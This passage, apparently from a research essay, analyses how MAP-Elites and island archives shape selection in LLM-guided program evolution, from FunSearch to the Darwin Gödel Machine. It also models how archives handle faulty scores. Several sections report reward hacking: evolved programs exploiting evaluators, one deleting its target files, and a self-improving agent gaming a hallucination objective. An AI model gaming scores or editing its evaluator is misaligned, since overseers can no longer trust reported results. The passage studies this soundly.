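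The evidence that the islands helped is thin. In one test the goal was a full-size admissible set, a structure from which mathematicians can build large cap sets. FunSearch found it in 2 of 5 runs, and a version with a single island found it in none. A version that showed the model one program at a time instead of two succeeded once. FunSearch's average result was better than either alternative's, but five runs are too few to reliably distinguish two successes from one or none.

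### AlphaEvolve's program database

AlphaEvolve is more capable than FunSearch, but its archive is less well documented. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe the algorithm in one sentence, as inspired by a combination of MAP-Elites and islands. They don't specify the cells, the number of islands or the rule for choosing parents. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which examines an open-source counterpart, also notes the lack of detail. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of the features that keep the programs varied.

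Novikov and colleagues describe the database as a way to bring earlier ideas back into later prompts. In each round, it supplies a parent program for the language model to edit and other programs as inspiration.

AlphaEvolve can also optimize several scores at once. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improves the result on the one score the user cares about. They suspect that programs that do well on different scores are built differently, so the model gets more varied examples. Adding a score for simplicity, for example, may therefore also add variety.

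### OpenEvolve: cells, parents and migration

OpenEvolve is an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve. According to the documentation of OpenEvolve, its built-in descriptors are complexity, which is code length, and diversity, which is structural diversity. Users can add others, such as memory use. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve to improve the rules by which a language model discards stored data, and sets out one round of the search:

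1. Draw a parent from the MAP-Elites grid of one island. Each island has its own grid.
2. Build a prompt from the parent and a few other programs in the archive.
3. Ask the language model for an edit and apply it to the parent.
4. Run the new program through a series of tests.
5. Place it in its cell if it passes the tests and outscores the current elite.

The new program stays on its parent's island, so each island develops its own lines of descent.

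In Mouret and Clune's examples, the descriptor usually records something the user cares about, such as a robot's weight or a drug's cost. Code length and structural diversity instead describe how a program is written. Two versions of the same method can occupy different cells because one has more lines, and two different methods of similar length may compete for one cell.

Systems also measure the diversity feature differently. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies* compares embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from the code. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves methods for finding relevant documents, counts the edits needed to turn one program into another. Both measures depend on which other programs the search has already found, so the same program could be placed in a different cell at a different point in the run.

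The documentation's example configuration adds performance as a third descriptor feature. A low-scoring program then competes only with other low scorers, so it can survive alongside the best programs of the same length and diversity. But three features with ten intervals each would make 1,000 cells per island, and the same example limits the population to 500 programs across five islands. Most cells would be empty, few programs would ever compete for the same cell, and the population limit might affect which programs survive more than the cells do.

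### How much the search explores

In this setting, exploiting means building on programs that already score well, and exploring means trying others. OpenEvolve's documentation lists elite, diverse and exploratory ways of choosing programs but doesn't specify their proportions. Its example configuration includes three top performers and two programs chosen for diversity in the prompt.

*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) presents DeepEvolve, which builds on the best algorithm on the current island with probability 0.7 and explores with probability 0.3. DeepEvolve also draws five algorithms as inspiration from an archive that the paper describes as following MAP-Elites. This archive holds only ten algorithms by default, and the five always include the current best. Mouret and Clune's MAP-Elites would keep an elite for every cell it could fill,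 so the two archives can hold quite different amounts of variety.

Accounts of OpenEvolve disagree about where the parent program comes from. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies* and *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) both describe it as coming from the grid. The latter, which used the system to look for one-to-one matchings between sets of mathematical objects, describes the choice as random. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) instead describes parents drawn from an archive of elites, with an occasional exploratory choice, and a grid that only supplies extra programs as inspiration. *ThetaEvolve* mentions a separate list of the top performers across all islands, which OpenEvolve uses when exploiting. The accounts may describe different versions or settings.

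The disagreement matters because the choice of parents determines how much the archive softens selection. If the search picks parents at random from the grid, a low-scoring elite has as many descendants, on average, as a high-scoring one. If it picks them mostly from a list of top scorers, nearly all new programs descend from those scorers, and the grid affects only the examples shown to the model alongside them. The second method is close to an ordinary score-driven search with a more varied prompt.

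### Migration between islands

Islands protect variety by delaying competition, so a program that would lose to the overall leader can develop on its own island for a while. However, two islands may arrive at the same method separately, because nothing forces them to differ. MAP-Elites cells keep programs different, but only in the features the researcher chose. Systems that use both islands and cells get some protection from each.

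Many systems arrange their islands in a ring and periodically copy good programs to neighboring islands. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a balance between keeping populations separate, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one high scorer, and migrating programs to spread promising discoveries. The balance depends on how many programs move and how often. In *RankEvolve*, the top fraction of each island's programs moves to adjacent islands after a set number of rounds. Each program can migrate only once, but its descendants can migrate too, so a successful lineage could travel around the whole ring in stages.

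*AgenticEvolve* (2026) leaves more of the choice to the language model. On each island, a coding agent works continuously and sees a summary of the island's elites. At intervals the system gathers the elites of the two neighboring islands, selects the highest scorers and offers the agent those it hasn't seen. The agent decides whether to look at one, borrow from it or replace its current program with it.

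### A collection or a single winner

Mouret and Clune's algorithm returns the whole archive. Their example is a drug company that wants to know how a drug's performance changes with the size of the molecule and the cost of producing it. The company can learn this from the archive but not from the best elite alone.

AI discovery systems mostly use the archive to find one top scorer. Novikov and colleagues draw AlphaEvolve's output as a single "Best program". OpenEvolve's library returns the best code, and Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* describes a search that continues until a new solution meets the performance target. FunSearch is a partial exception because its users can retrieve several programs at any time, though these are still the highest-scoring ones.

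The purpose of the varied programs is to help the search. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* explains that the grid gives OpenEvolve a diverse pool to draw from, which makes it less likely to get stuck in a local optimum, and *RankEvolve* gives the same reason. This is a legitimate use of MAP-Elites, since Mouret and Clune point out that any method that fills a map with good candidates can also be used to find the best one, and their retina experiment is an example.

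A user who receives only the highest-scoring program can lose the protection an archive might offer against a faulty score. Suppose the program that scored 70 in the worked example was an exploit and the other three elites were legitimate. A researcher who received the whole archive could examine all four programs, but one who received only the highest-scoring program would have just the exploit. The legitimate programs would still be in the database, and OpenEvolve includes a tool that displays the grid, but the user would have to decide to look for them.

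Reading a program's code can reveal things that its score doesn't measure. One of FunSearch's programs raised the known lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues studied its code and noticed that it treated groups of coordinates symmetrically, so they limited the search to symmetric constructions and improved the bound further. That program already had a top score, though, and a smaller construction built on an equally useful idea could easily have stayed in the database unread.

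## Open-ended search and models of what is interesting

Open-ended algorithms drop the grid that MAP-Elites uses, so they don't need descriptor features chosen in advance. They start with an archive of one or a few candidates and keep adding candidates that are both new and worth building on. The search has no final target, so it can in principle go on forever.

In a search without cells, a near-copy does not have to beat an existing elite to be kept, so the search needs another way to exclude trivial variations. Whether a candidate is worth building on is hard to express as a formula, because its value as a stepping stone shows only later. Researchers have therefore tried asking a language model to judge this.

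### OMNI

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, proposed using a language model as a "model of interestingness". The authors include Lehman and Stanley, who introduced novelty search. Citing Goodhart's law, the paper argues that optimizing any fixed formula for novelty or diversity tends to produce results that fit the formula but miss its purpose. For example, an agent can earn a high novelty score with many superficially different but trivial solutions.

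OMNI chooses tasks for a single agent to practice, rather than programs to mutate. The agent learns by trial and error, and at each point there are far more possible tasks than it could ever try. OMNI first estimates learning progress, which is how fast the agent's success rate on a task is changing. It keeps two running averages of the success rate, one slower to change than the other, and takes the gap between them:

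learning progress = |recent average − slower average|

The method adjusts both averages so that changes at low success rates count for more, then takes the gap between them. Tasks the agent always fails or has already mastered have no learning progress. A task it is starting to forget does have learning progress, so the agent returns to it.

Learning progress alone can't distinguish useful skills from useless ones. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly new patterns and learns something each time. OMNI therefore gives a language model a description of the environment, the tasks the agent already does well, the tasks to judge and some examples of good choices. The model predicts which tasks people would find interesting. OMNI multiplies the sampling weight of each task judged boring by 0.001, then rescales the weights into probabilities.

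One test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. It included 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones (repeats with different numbers, such as collecting several pieces of wood) and 1,023 extremely hard ones. If the agent were making equal progress on all the interesting and boring tasks and none on the hard ones, it would spend 86% of its practice on the boring tasks without the language model. That would fall to 0.6% if the model labeled every task correctly.

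OMNI did better than random task choice and learning progress alone in Crafter and two other environments. But the Crafter test is easy for the language model. The experimenters decided which tasks were boring and made them by changing numbers in the interesting ones, and spotting that kind of repetition takes little judgment.

### The language model's judgment as a score

The label "interesting" or "boring" is still a score, with only two values, and the search depends on it heavily. If the model wrongly labels one of the 15 interesting tasks in the example above as boring, that task's share of practice falls from 6.6% to about 0.007%. The agent would then hardly ever attempt the task, so its results would be unlikely to reveal the mistake.

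OMNI makes the score harder to game because a language model can classify a small variation as more of the same, whereas a distance formula counts it as new. OMNI also gives the model information about what the agent can already do, so the model's judgments of what is interesting change as the agent learns.

The Crafter experiment has two further safeguards that depend little on the language model. The task list is fixed, so nothing rewrites the tasks to get better labels. The game determines whether the agent has completed a task, so a mistaken "interesting" label wastes practice but can't make the agent appear to have a skill it lacks. An automated research system has neither safeguard if one language model writes hypotheses, another rates how interesting they are, and the best-rated ones become parents. Selection then favors any wording that raises the rating, as it did when Wahi's revised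 prompt did well with a judge by using words that judge tended to prefer.

### Testing the judgment on theorems

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) uses Mathlib, a large library of mathematics with computer-checked proofs, to check how well a language model's idea of what is interesting matches people's. Mathematicians have left three kinds of evidence in Mathlib about which theorems they value. The library's file documentation lists 3,205 theorems as main results. Four curated lists link to theorems, one of them a well-known list of 100. Comments in the code give names to 1,684 theorems, such as Fermat's little theorem.

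Gangloff compared two ways of predicting these choices. In one, a language model from 2024, Qwen2.5-32B, rated how significant working mathematicians would consider each theorem. In the other, a statistical model weighted measurable features of the statement and proof, including their length, the number of layers of earlier results beneath the theorem and the mix of subfields the proof draws on. All these features are available as soon as the theorem has a proof. The table shows the probability that each method ranks a theorem that mathematicians singled out above one from the same subfield that they didn't. Guessing would give 0.5.

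| Predictor | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Use in later proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Language model, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Measurable features, weighted together | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Features and language model combined | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The language model judges fairly well, but it still misorders about one pair in four on main results. When Gangloff also showed it the proofs, it matched the features on main results and named theorems and beat them on the curated lists. Gangloff attributes that advantage to the model's knowledge of the canon, meaning the results that people teach, survey and list as landmarks. This knowledge would be less help to a system looking for new results, which aren't in the canon yet.

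Gangloff tested whether mathematicians agree enough on what is interesting for a judge to succeed. The test fitted a single set of feature weights to main results, curated lists and named theorems together, then compared their accuracy on each kind of evidence with that of weights fitted to that kind alone. For main results, the shared weights scored 0.758 and the separate weights scored 0.783, so the shared weights kept (0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5), or 91%, of the accuracy above guessing. The figures were 99% for curated lists and 98% for named theorems. Individual authors had stable tastes of their own, but these were small compared with what they shared.

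How often later proofs used a theorem only weakly predicted whether mathematicians had singled it out, and adding this information to the other features changed the accuracy by at most 0.003. This weak link is a bigger problem for open-ended search, because an archive needs candidates that later work will build on. A judge that matched mathematicians' taste perfectly could still pass over a dull lemma that many later proofs need.

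Gangloff's test also involved no selection pressure on the theorems. All were correct, contributors had thought them worth adding to the library, and nobody wrote them to score well with the judge. A search that selects strongly on the same judgment could reach theorems where that judgment fails. The shared weights favor deep proofs that draw on many subfields and are long relative to the statement, so a system could raise its score by writing roundabout proofs.

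A system can also learn its own measure of what is interesting. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, used evolutionary algorithms to find ways of scoring mathematical objects. Gangloff objects that such systems learn from their own exploration, independently of what people select.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, took a simpler approach to admission, with no model of interestingness. Their system evolves coding agents, which are programs that let a language model read, write and run code. Each agent produces new agents by editing its own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change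 instead:

1. Start the archive with one simple agent. It has a fixed language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files.
2. Choose a parent from the whole archive. An agent's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but it never reaches zero.
3. Have the parent examine the logs of its own test results, propose a feature to add and write that feature into its own code. The result is a new agent.
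4. Test the new agent on 10 coding tasks to see whether it can still edit code. If it passes, test it on 50 more.
5. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, and discard it otherwise. Then return to step 2.

The system tests agents in stages on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents solve problems in existing Python projects. An agent that solves more than 40% of the first 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive takes another 140, so only the most promising agents get the longest test. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on Polyglot, where most tasks involve writing a solution from scratch in one of several programming languages.

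The rule in step 5 is a minimal criterion. The system keeps an agent even if it solves fewer tasks than its parent, and it doesn't check whether the agent is new or interesting. In the SWE-bench run, about 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3%) could still edit code.

Variety comes mainly from step 2. In a simplified version of the rule, an agent's weight is its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has nine children gets a weight of 5. One that solves 40% and has one child gets 20, so it is four times as likely to be the next parent. Dividing by the number of children keeps the search from focusing only on the current leader, and it requires no descriptor.

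### Results and controls

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations, producing one new agent in each. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% for the first agent to 50.0% for the best. On Polyglot, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain was smaller on the full benchmark (16.5 points rather than 24), as one would expect when a search picks its winner using a small set of tasks.

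Much of the improvement carried over to other settings. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent reached 59.5% and the first agent 19.0%.

The Polyglot agent did less well with other language models, beating the first agent by 1.3 points with one and 1.2 with another. Zhang and colleagues present these results as evidence that the improvements generalize, but such small gains suggest that many of the changes mainly helped the model the agent had evolved with.

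The paper's main test of the archive is a comparison with a version that has no archive and always modifies the latest agent that can still edit code. If a change makes the agent worse, all later agents inherit the damage. This version ended at 23.0% on SWE-bench and 14.0% on Polyglot, close to where it started. The test is weak because an ordinary score-driven search would return to its best agent after a bad change.

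An appendix to the paper reports the more useful comparison. A version called DGM Greedy always picks the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modifies the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modifies the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

On both benchmarks, always building on the top scorer achieved about two thirds of the full system's gain, so a fair estimate is that the archive's wider choice of parents added the remaining third. The estimate is rough because the Polyglot difference is four tasks out of 50. Still, this eight-point difference is probably more than chance, since three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

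In the SWE-bench run, the archive seems to have helped by letting the search build on lower-scoring agents. Two ancestors of the best agent, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, and the greedy version would not have built on either.

The wider choice of parents therefore helped the system reach higher benchmark scores. It did not stop the system from gaming a flawed objective in a separate experiment on reducing hallucination.

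### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that gets better at coding will also get better at rewriting its own code. This wouldn't work for poetry, because writing better poems doesn't help an agent edit a program. The Darwin Gödel Machine also fixes the step that turns test results into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations by combining a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies agents, into one program that the meta agent can rewrite, including its own part. The archive works much as before, with parents chosen for having high scores and few working children.

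On Polyglot, the new system made gains comparable to those of the Darwin Gödel Machine, although it was not designed specifically for coding. It also got better at predicting which research papers reviewers would accept and at designing reward functions for robots, and these improvements held on tasks not used in the search. Some of the changes it made to its own procedure were general, such as adding persistent memory and performance tracking. Agents evolved on paper review and robotics were better at producing agents that grade solutions to olympiad-level math problems. Nearly all of that benefit came from the transferred meta agent.

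Zhang and colleagues report that versions without open-ended exploration made little or no progress, and conclude that exploration is necessary. This result helps compare an archive with a search that keeps its top scorer only if the version without exploration kept building on its best agent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the version that continued from the latest agent stalled, but the greedy version, which built on the best agent, improved a great deal. A near-total failure is therefore weak evidence that the archive beats an ordinary score-driven search.

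The main experiments also kept the evaluation and the method of choosing parents fixed. Zhang and colleagues note that a fully self-referential system should be able to change both, and they report preliminary results on letting the system change how it picks parents. Fixing the evaluation prevents an agent from raising its score by editing its evaluator instead of improving.

### The Station

*The Station* (2025) describes an open world in which a group of AI agents freely choose their actions, including what to pursue. An agent might post a question in a public room, draft a plan in a private one and then submit an experiment. Agents also write papers that others can read and build on. This shared literature serves as an archive, without cells or a novelty score.

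Wesley (2026), in *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment*, tested the Station on 12 construction problems from AlphaEvolve's catalogue and on two further case studies. The agents came from different model families and shared a research goal, but they had no coordinator or scripted sequence of steps. They obtained new results on five problems:

- a new infinite family of finite-field Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction
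- new arrangements of 604 spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions
- a new record for the discretized Kakeya needle problem
- a new record for the sign uncertainty problem
- a much better lower bound for Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, which concerns the differences between two sets of whole numbers

The agents also found new infinite families of constructions for a problem about book Ramsey numbers, and produced theorems and analyses explaining how they work. But mathematical constructions have clear measures of progress, so these results don't show how well the agents choose directions without a score to guide them.

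Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, studied that harder case. They expected that agents might judge scientific value differently from human researchers, and that agents might choose easy questions and then argue that these are important. Du and Chung call the second problem the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is good.

They added two mechanisms to counter these problems. A Supervisor agent requires every other agent to submit a research proposal and stick to it for a set period, and allows a change of direction only in exceptional cases. Every 50 rounds, the system also asks the agents to assess their own work, often from the point of view of a human researcher in the field. GPT-5.5 writes all these assessments, whichever model the agent normally uses.

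Du and Chung took the research questions of three papers selected for oral presentation at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They withheld the findings and turned off web access, and six agents worked on each question for 300 rounds. Du and Chung also split each paper's main findings into 10 to 12 parts, and GPT-5.5 counted how many of these appeared, with evidence, in the final report. Human experts who graded reports without knowing which system wrote them largely agreed with these counts. Two other systems, Codex Multiagent-v2 and AI Scientist-v2, had the same total experiment time. AI Scientist-v2 ran with three language models, so the table gives a range for it.

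| Research question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing agent form internal plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do language-model outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do recurrent networks represent time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |

The Station's average was 62.7%. Removing both new mechanisms lowered its result on the first question from 75.8% to 57.9%, still far ahead of the other systems. So most of its lead on that question did not come from those mechanisms, but perhaps from having several agents follow their own directions. On the second question, the other systems mostly stopped after confirming that the structure exists, while the Station's agents often pursued questions raised by their first findings.

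Matching a published paper is a narrow measure of research value, because a report gets no credit for a good finding that isn't in the paper. Du and Chung therefore also ran the Station on two questions with no paper to match, and screened the results by hand. Some results closely matched findings that human researchers published after the models' knowledge cutoff. The agents also proposed a new explanation for why behavioral traits sometimes fail to pass between language models through unrelated data, and a way to restore the transfer.

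The agents did worst on findings that required sustained work. For example, they could locate representations of the game-playing agent's plans but missed the paper's finding that it plans both forward and backward. They also spent considerable effort on directions that human researchers find uninteresting or unpromising, despite regular prompts to take a researcher's point of view.

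## How much an archive weakens selection on a score

Experiments on research systems rarely show how an archive affects selection on a faulty score, because nobody knows the true value of the candidates. In a small model, those values can be assumed. The model here follows Manheim and Garrabrant's account of chance error, in which a score is a true value plus noise. A search produces 10,000 candidates, each with a value and an error drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A value of 2 therefore means two standard deviations better than the average candidate.

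Plain maximizing keeps only the candidate with the highest score. The archive in the model instead sorts the candidates at random into 100 cells of 100 candidates each and keeps the top scorer in each cell.

### The best of 10,000 and the best of 100

Scores have variance 2, so their standard deviation is √2, or 1.41. The calculation also needs the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 draws, this is half the expected range, which Cook (2026) gives as 5.015 in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, so the expected maximum is 2.51. For larger samples, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the formula (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. For 10,000 draws, the formula gives 3.86, and the exact value is 3.85.

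Multiplying by 1.41 gives the expected top score, and with equal variances half of it is error on average.

| | Best of 100 (one cell) | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 3.55 | 5.45 |
| Expected true value | 1.77 | 2.72 |
| Expected overrating | 1.77 | 2.72 |

The typical elite is less overrated than the overall winner, but its value is also lower by exactly the same amount. If the only worry is that the winner's score is too high, an archive is unnecessary. *Embedded Agency* calls this kind of error the easiest to beat, since Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Here, halving every score removes the overrating and leaves the ranking unchanged.

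When hard selection does damage, a researcher can also weaken it by stopping the search early, which takes fewer evaluations than building an archive. Drawing 100 candidates and keeping the top scorer gives an expected value of 1.77, the same as picking a random elite from the archive, which needed 100 times as many evaluations. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline in their environments.

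### Putting a number on selection pressure

Researchers who study language models often measure selection pressure by how far it shifts the distribution of outputs. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when selection changes nothing. For the best of n draws, the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) obtains it from ranks. Give each candidate a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of all possible candidates that it outscores. Without selection every rank is equally likely, so the density is 1. The best of n has a rank below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of these densities over the selected candidates:

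∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 1.4 for the best of 10, 3.6 for the best of 100 and 8.2 for the best of 10,000. By this measure, the selection pressure inside a cell of the model archive is less than half that in the whole pool.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In its simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs. The divergence then can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, however large n is, because selection can at most return the better output every time. The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws.

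This gap can matter when the score has an exploit. If one program turns up once in 1,000 draws and outscores everything else, the best of 10,000 draws is almost always that program, and selecting from more draws does almost no further harm. The true divergence levels off at log 1,000, or 6.9, while the formula gives 8.2 at 10,000 draws and keeps rising.

We can infer little about the damage from the amount of selection pressure alone. Wahi shows that if the evaluator's errors all lie within a range of width M, selection can change the average overrating by at most M × √(KL/2). But the average can't change by more than M anyway, so the bound is informative only when the KL divergence is below 2. By the formula above, that means 19 candidates or fewer, and a cell of 100 is far beyond that limit.

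What matters is where the errors are. In another of Wahi's examples, a model has five possible outputs. One that appears 16% of the time has a true value of 0.9 and a score of 0.8. The rarest, at one draw in 200, has a true value of 0.1 and a perfect score of 1. Working through the example for different numbers of draws gives these expected true values:

| Draws | Expected true value of the top scorer |
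|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 |

The best number of draws here is eight, so an archive with about eight candidates per cell would do well, but one with 100 per cell would do slightly worse than no selection at all. In the normal model, the expected value keeps rising with the number of draws, so cells with fewer candidates always have weaker elites on average. A researcher usually can't tell which case applies without knowing the errors.

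### What the archive is for

The highest-scoring of all 10,000 candidates always stays in the archive, because no rival in its cell can displace it. A system that builds an archive and then returns its top scorer therefore makes the same choice as plain maximizing over the same pool. The archive can improve the choice only if the final selection is based on something other than the original score.

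Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves a related result about language models. Training a model hard toward one objective concentrates its outputs on whatever is best by that objective. Keeping a varied set of outputs and choosing among them later does better only if a different output is best by the objective used for that choice.

Suppose the researcher has a second evaluation, not used to guide the search, that shows each candidate's true value. It takes too many resources to run on 10,000 candidates, but the researcher can run it on 100. Checking the 100 elites and keeping the best gives an expected value of 3.74, much higher than 2.72.

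Most of that gain comes from the check, though. The fair comparison is with a shortlist of the 100 highest scorers from the whole pool, which needs no cells or descriptors and takes the same effort to check.

| What the researcher does | Expected value of the final choice |
|---|---|
| Takes the top scorer of the pool or of the archive | 2.72 |
| Checks 100 candidates picked at random | 2.51 |
| Checks the 100 elites | 3.74 |
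| Checks the 100 top scorers | 3.78 |
| Checks all 10,000 | 3.85 |

The shortlist contains the truly best candidate about 70% of the time and the archive about 60%, because the archive has to keep the winners of weak cells and drop good runners-up from strong ones. The difference is too small to matter in practice. If errors are independent, an archive offers no more protection than a list sorted by score.

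A less accurate check narrows the gain. If the check's error is as large as the first evaluator's but independent of it, and the researcher relies on the check alone, both methods reach about 3.0. If the check repeats the first evaluator's errors exactly, the result falls back to 2.72. Wahi warns that evaluators who look different can share a preference for length or familiar phrases, so a panel of judges may be much less independent than its size suggests. Averaging several measures helps when their errors are independent, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that the worst measure still determines how often the average has very large errors.

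### When similar candidates share an error

Evaluators often misjudge whole groups of candidates in the same way. A simulator that omits a drawback overrates every design that has it, and a judge that favors certain vocabulary overrates every hypothesis that uses it.

To represent this, we can divide the 10,000 candidates into 100 families of 100. Values vary as before, but all members of a family now have the same error, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 3, and there are no individual errors yet. The top scorer is now a good member of a badly overrated family, overrated by about 7.4 and worth about 2.7.

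The shortlist does much worse under these conditions. In a typical run, the most overrated family takes about half of the 100 places and a few others take most of the rest. The truly best candidate is equally likely to belong to any family, and it makes the shortlist only if its family is overrated enough, which happens roughly one time in eight. An accurate check of the shortlist finds a candidate worth about 3.2 or 3.3, compared with 3.85 for the best in the pool.

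Now suppose each cell of the archive contains exactly one family. All candidates in a cell then have the same error, so the highest scorer is also the most valuable. The best candidate in the pool is also the best in its own family, so the archive always holds it and an accurate check always finds it. If individual errors with variance 1 are added back, the archive reaches the 3.74 of the earlier calculation however large the family errors are, because a family error doesn't change the ranking within a cell.

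The advantage depends on the match between cells and families. If each cell contains equal numbers from several families, members of the more overrated ones push out the others. With 100 candidates to a cell and no individual errors, the chance that the archive keeps the truly best candidate falls quickly:

| Families in each cell | Chance that the archive holds the best candidate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
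| 2 | about 65% |
| 10 | about 26% |
| 100 | about 10% |
| (shortlist of the top 100) | about 13% |

In the last case, every cell contains a member of the most overrated family, so the archive amounts to running the same contest 100 times. The elites may look varied because they differ in the features that define the cells, but most of them have high scores because their family is overrated.

An archive therefore protects against a faulty score to the extent that its cells group candidates by the errors in their scores. This is hard to do with descriptors such as code length. If a simulator ignores memory use, programs that waste memory can be short or long, so sorting by length puts some in every cell. A descriptor that recorded memory use would keep them together, but a designer would include it only if they suspected that memory was the problem.

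Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They study the design of DNA and protein sequences, where a predictor can score an enormous number of candidates with little compute but a laboratory can test only a few. Because the predictor might be wrong, the aim is to find a set of high-scoring candidates that are all a minimum distance apart.

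Many methods encourage variety by adding a term to the training objective. Jiralerspong and colleagues work out which predictor errors each term protects against. The common entropy term, which rewards randomness in the choices, protects only against underrating a candidate. In an example with two candidates, a different term protects against overrating either one, but not both at once. When similar candidates share an error, the predictor overrates several of them together, so a term that encourages variety may not protect against it.

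In the model, anyone who knows the families could skip both the archive and the second check. Subtracting each family's average score from its members' scores removes almost all of the shared error, and the top scorer after this correction has an expected value of 3.83. This works because the model makes all families equally good on average. In real research, one family of methods may be better than the others, and the correction would erase its lead along with the error. The better argument for an archive with a second check is that it doesn't depend on families being equally good.

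### Adding exploits

The errors so far have been ordinary misjudgments, but exploits are more extreme. If errors are again independent and one candidate in 1,000 is a worthless exploit that outscores every legitimate candidate, a pool of 10,000 contains about ten exploits. Plain maximizing almost certainly returns one of them, and so does taking the archive's top scorer. How much of the archive remains legitimate depends on where the exploits land in it.

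If the exploits are scattered at random, a cell of 100 has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one, so about ten of the 100 elites are exploits. The second check rejects them and picks from the other 90, so the expected value barely changes, at 3.7. The shortlist also loses about ten places, and its expected value barely drops.

If all the exploits have the same descriptor, they compete for a single cell and the archive loses one elite out of 100, while the shortlist still loses ten. The difference is unimportant at this rate, but it grows as exploits become more common. If one candidate in 50 were an exploit, the pool would contain about 200 of them, enough to fill the shortlist twice. An archive that confined them to one cell would still have 99 legitimate elites, but if they were scattered across the cells, only about 13 cells would be free of them. Crowding is the problem an archive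 solves best, but only if the descriptor groups the exploits together.

The third possibility is the most damaging. A mutation can change a child's descriptor without removing the exploit it inherited. For example, a program that deletes its target files still deletes them after a mutation adds 50 lines elsewhere. The child then moves into a new cell, outscores the legitimate elite there and becomes a parent.

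The speed of this takeover is easy to estimate for MAP-Elites, with its random choice of parents. Suppose one cell out of 100 holds an exploit, every child of an exploit inherits it, and every child lands in a random cell. When k cells hold exploits, the next evaluation converts another with probability (k/100) × (1 − k/100). Adding up the expected waiting times gives

200 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/99) ≈ 1,035 evaluations

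to fill the whole archive, and about half that to fill 50 cells. If only half the children inherit the exploit, the takeover needs about 2,070 evaluations, still a small part of a run of 10,000. Real mutations mostly land in nearby cells, which would slow the spread. A search that always builds on its top scorer would switch to the exploit immediately, so MAP-Elites does buy time. But a second check that runs only at the end would then find 100 exploits and nothing to choose from.

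Both kinds of crowding happen outside the model. Oved and colleagues found a run whose top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a MAP-Elites archive that filled with candidates its evaluator had misjudged.

### What the model leaves out

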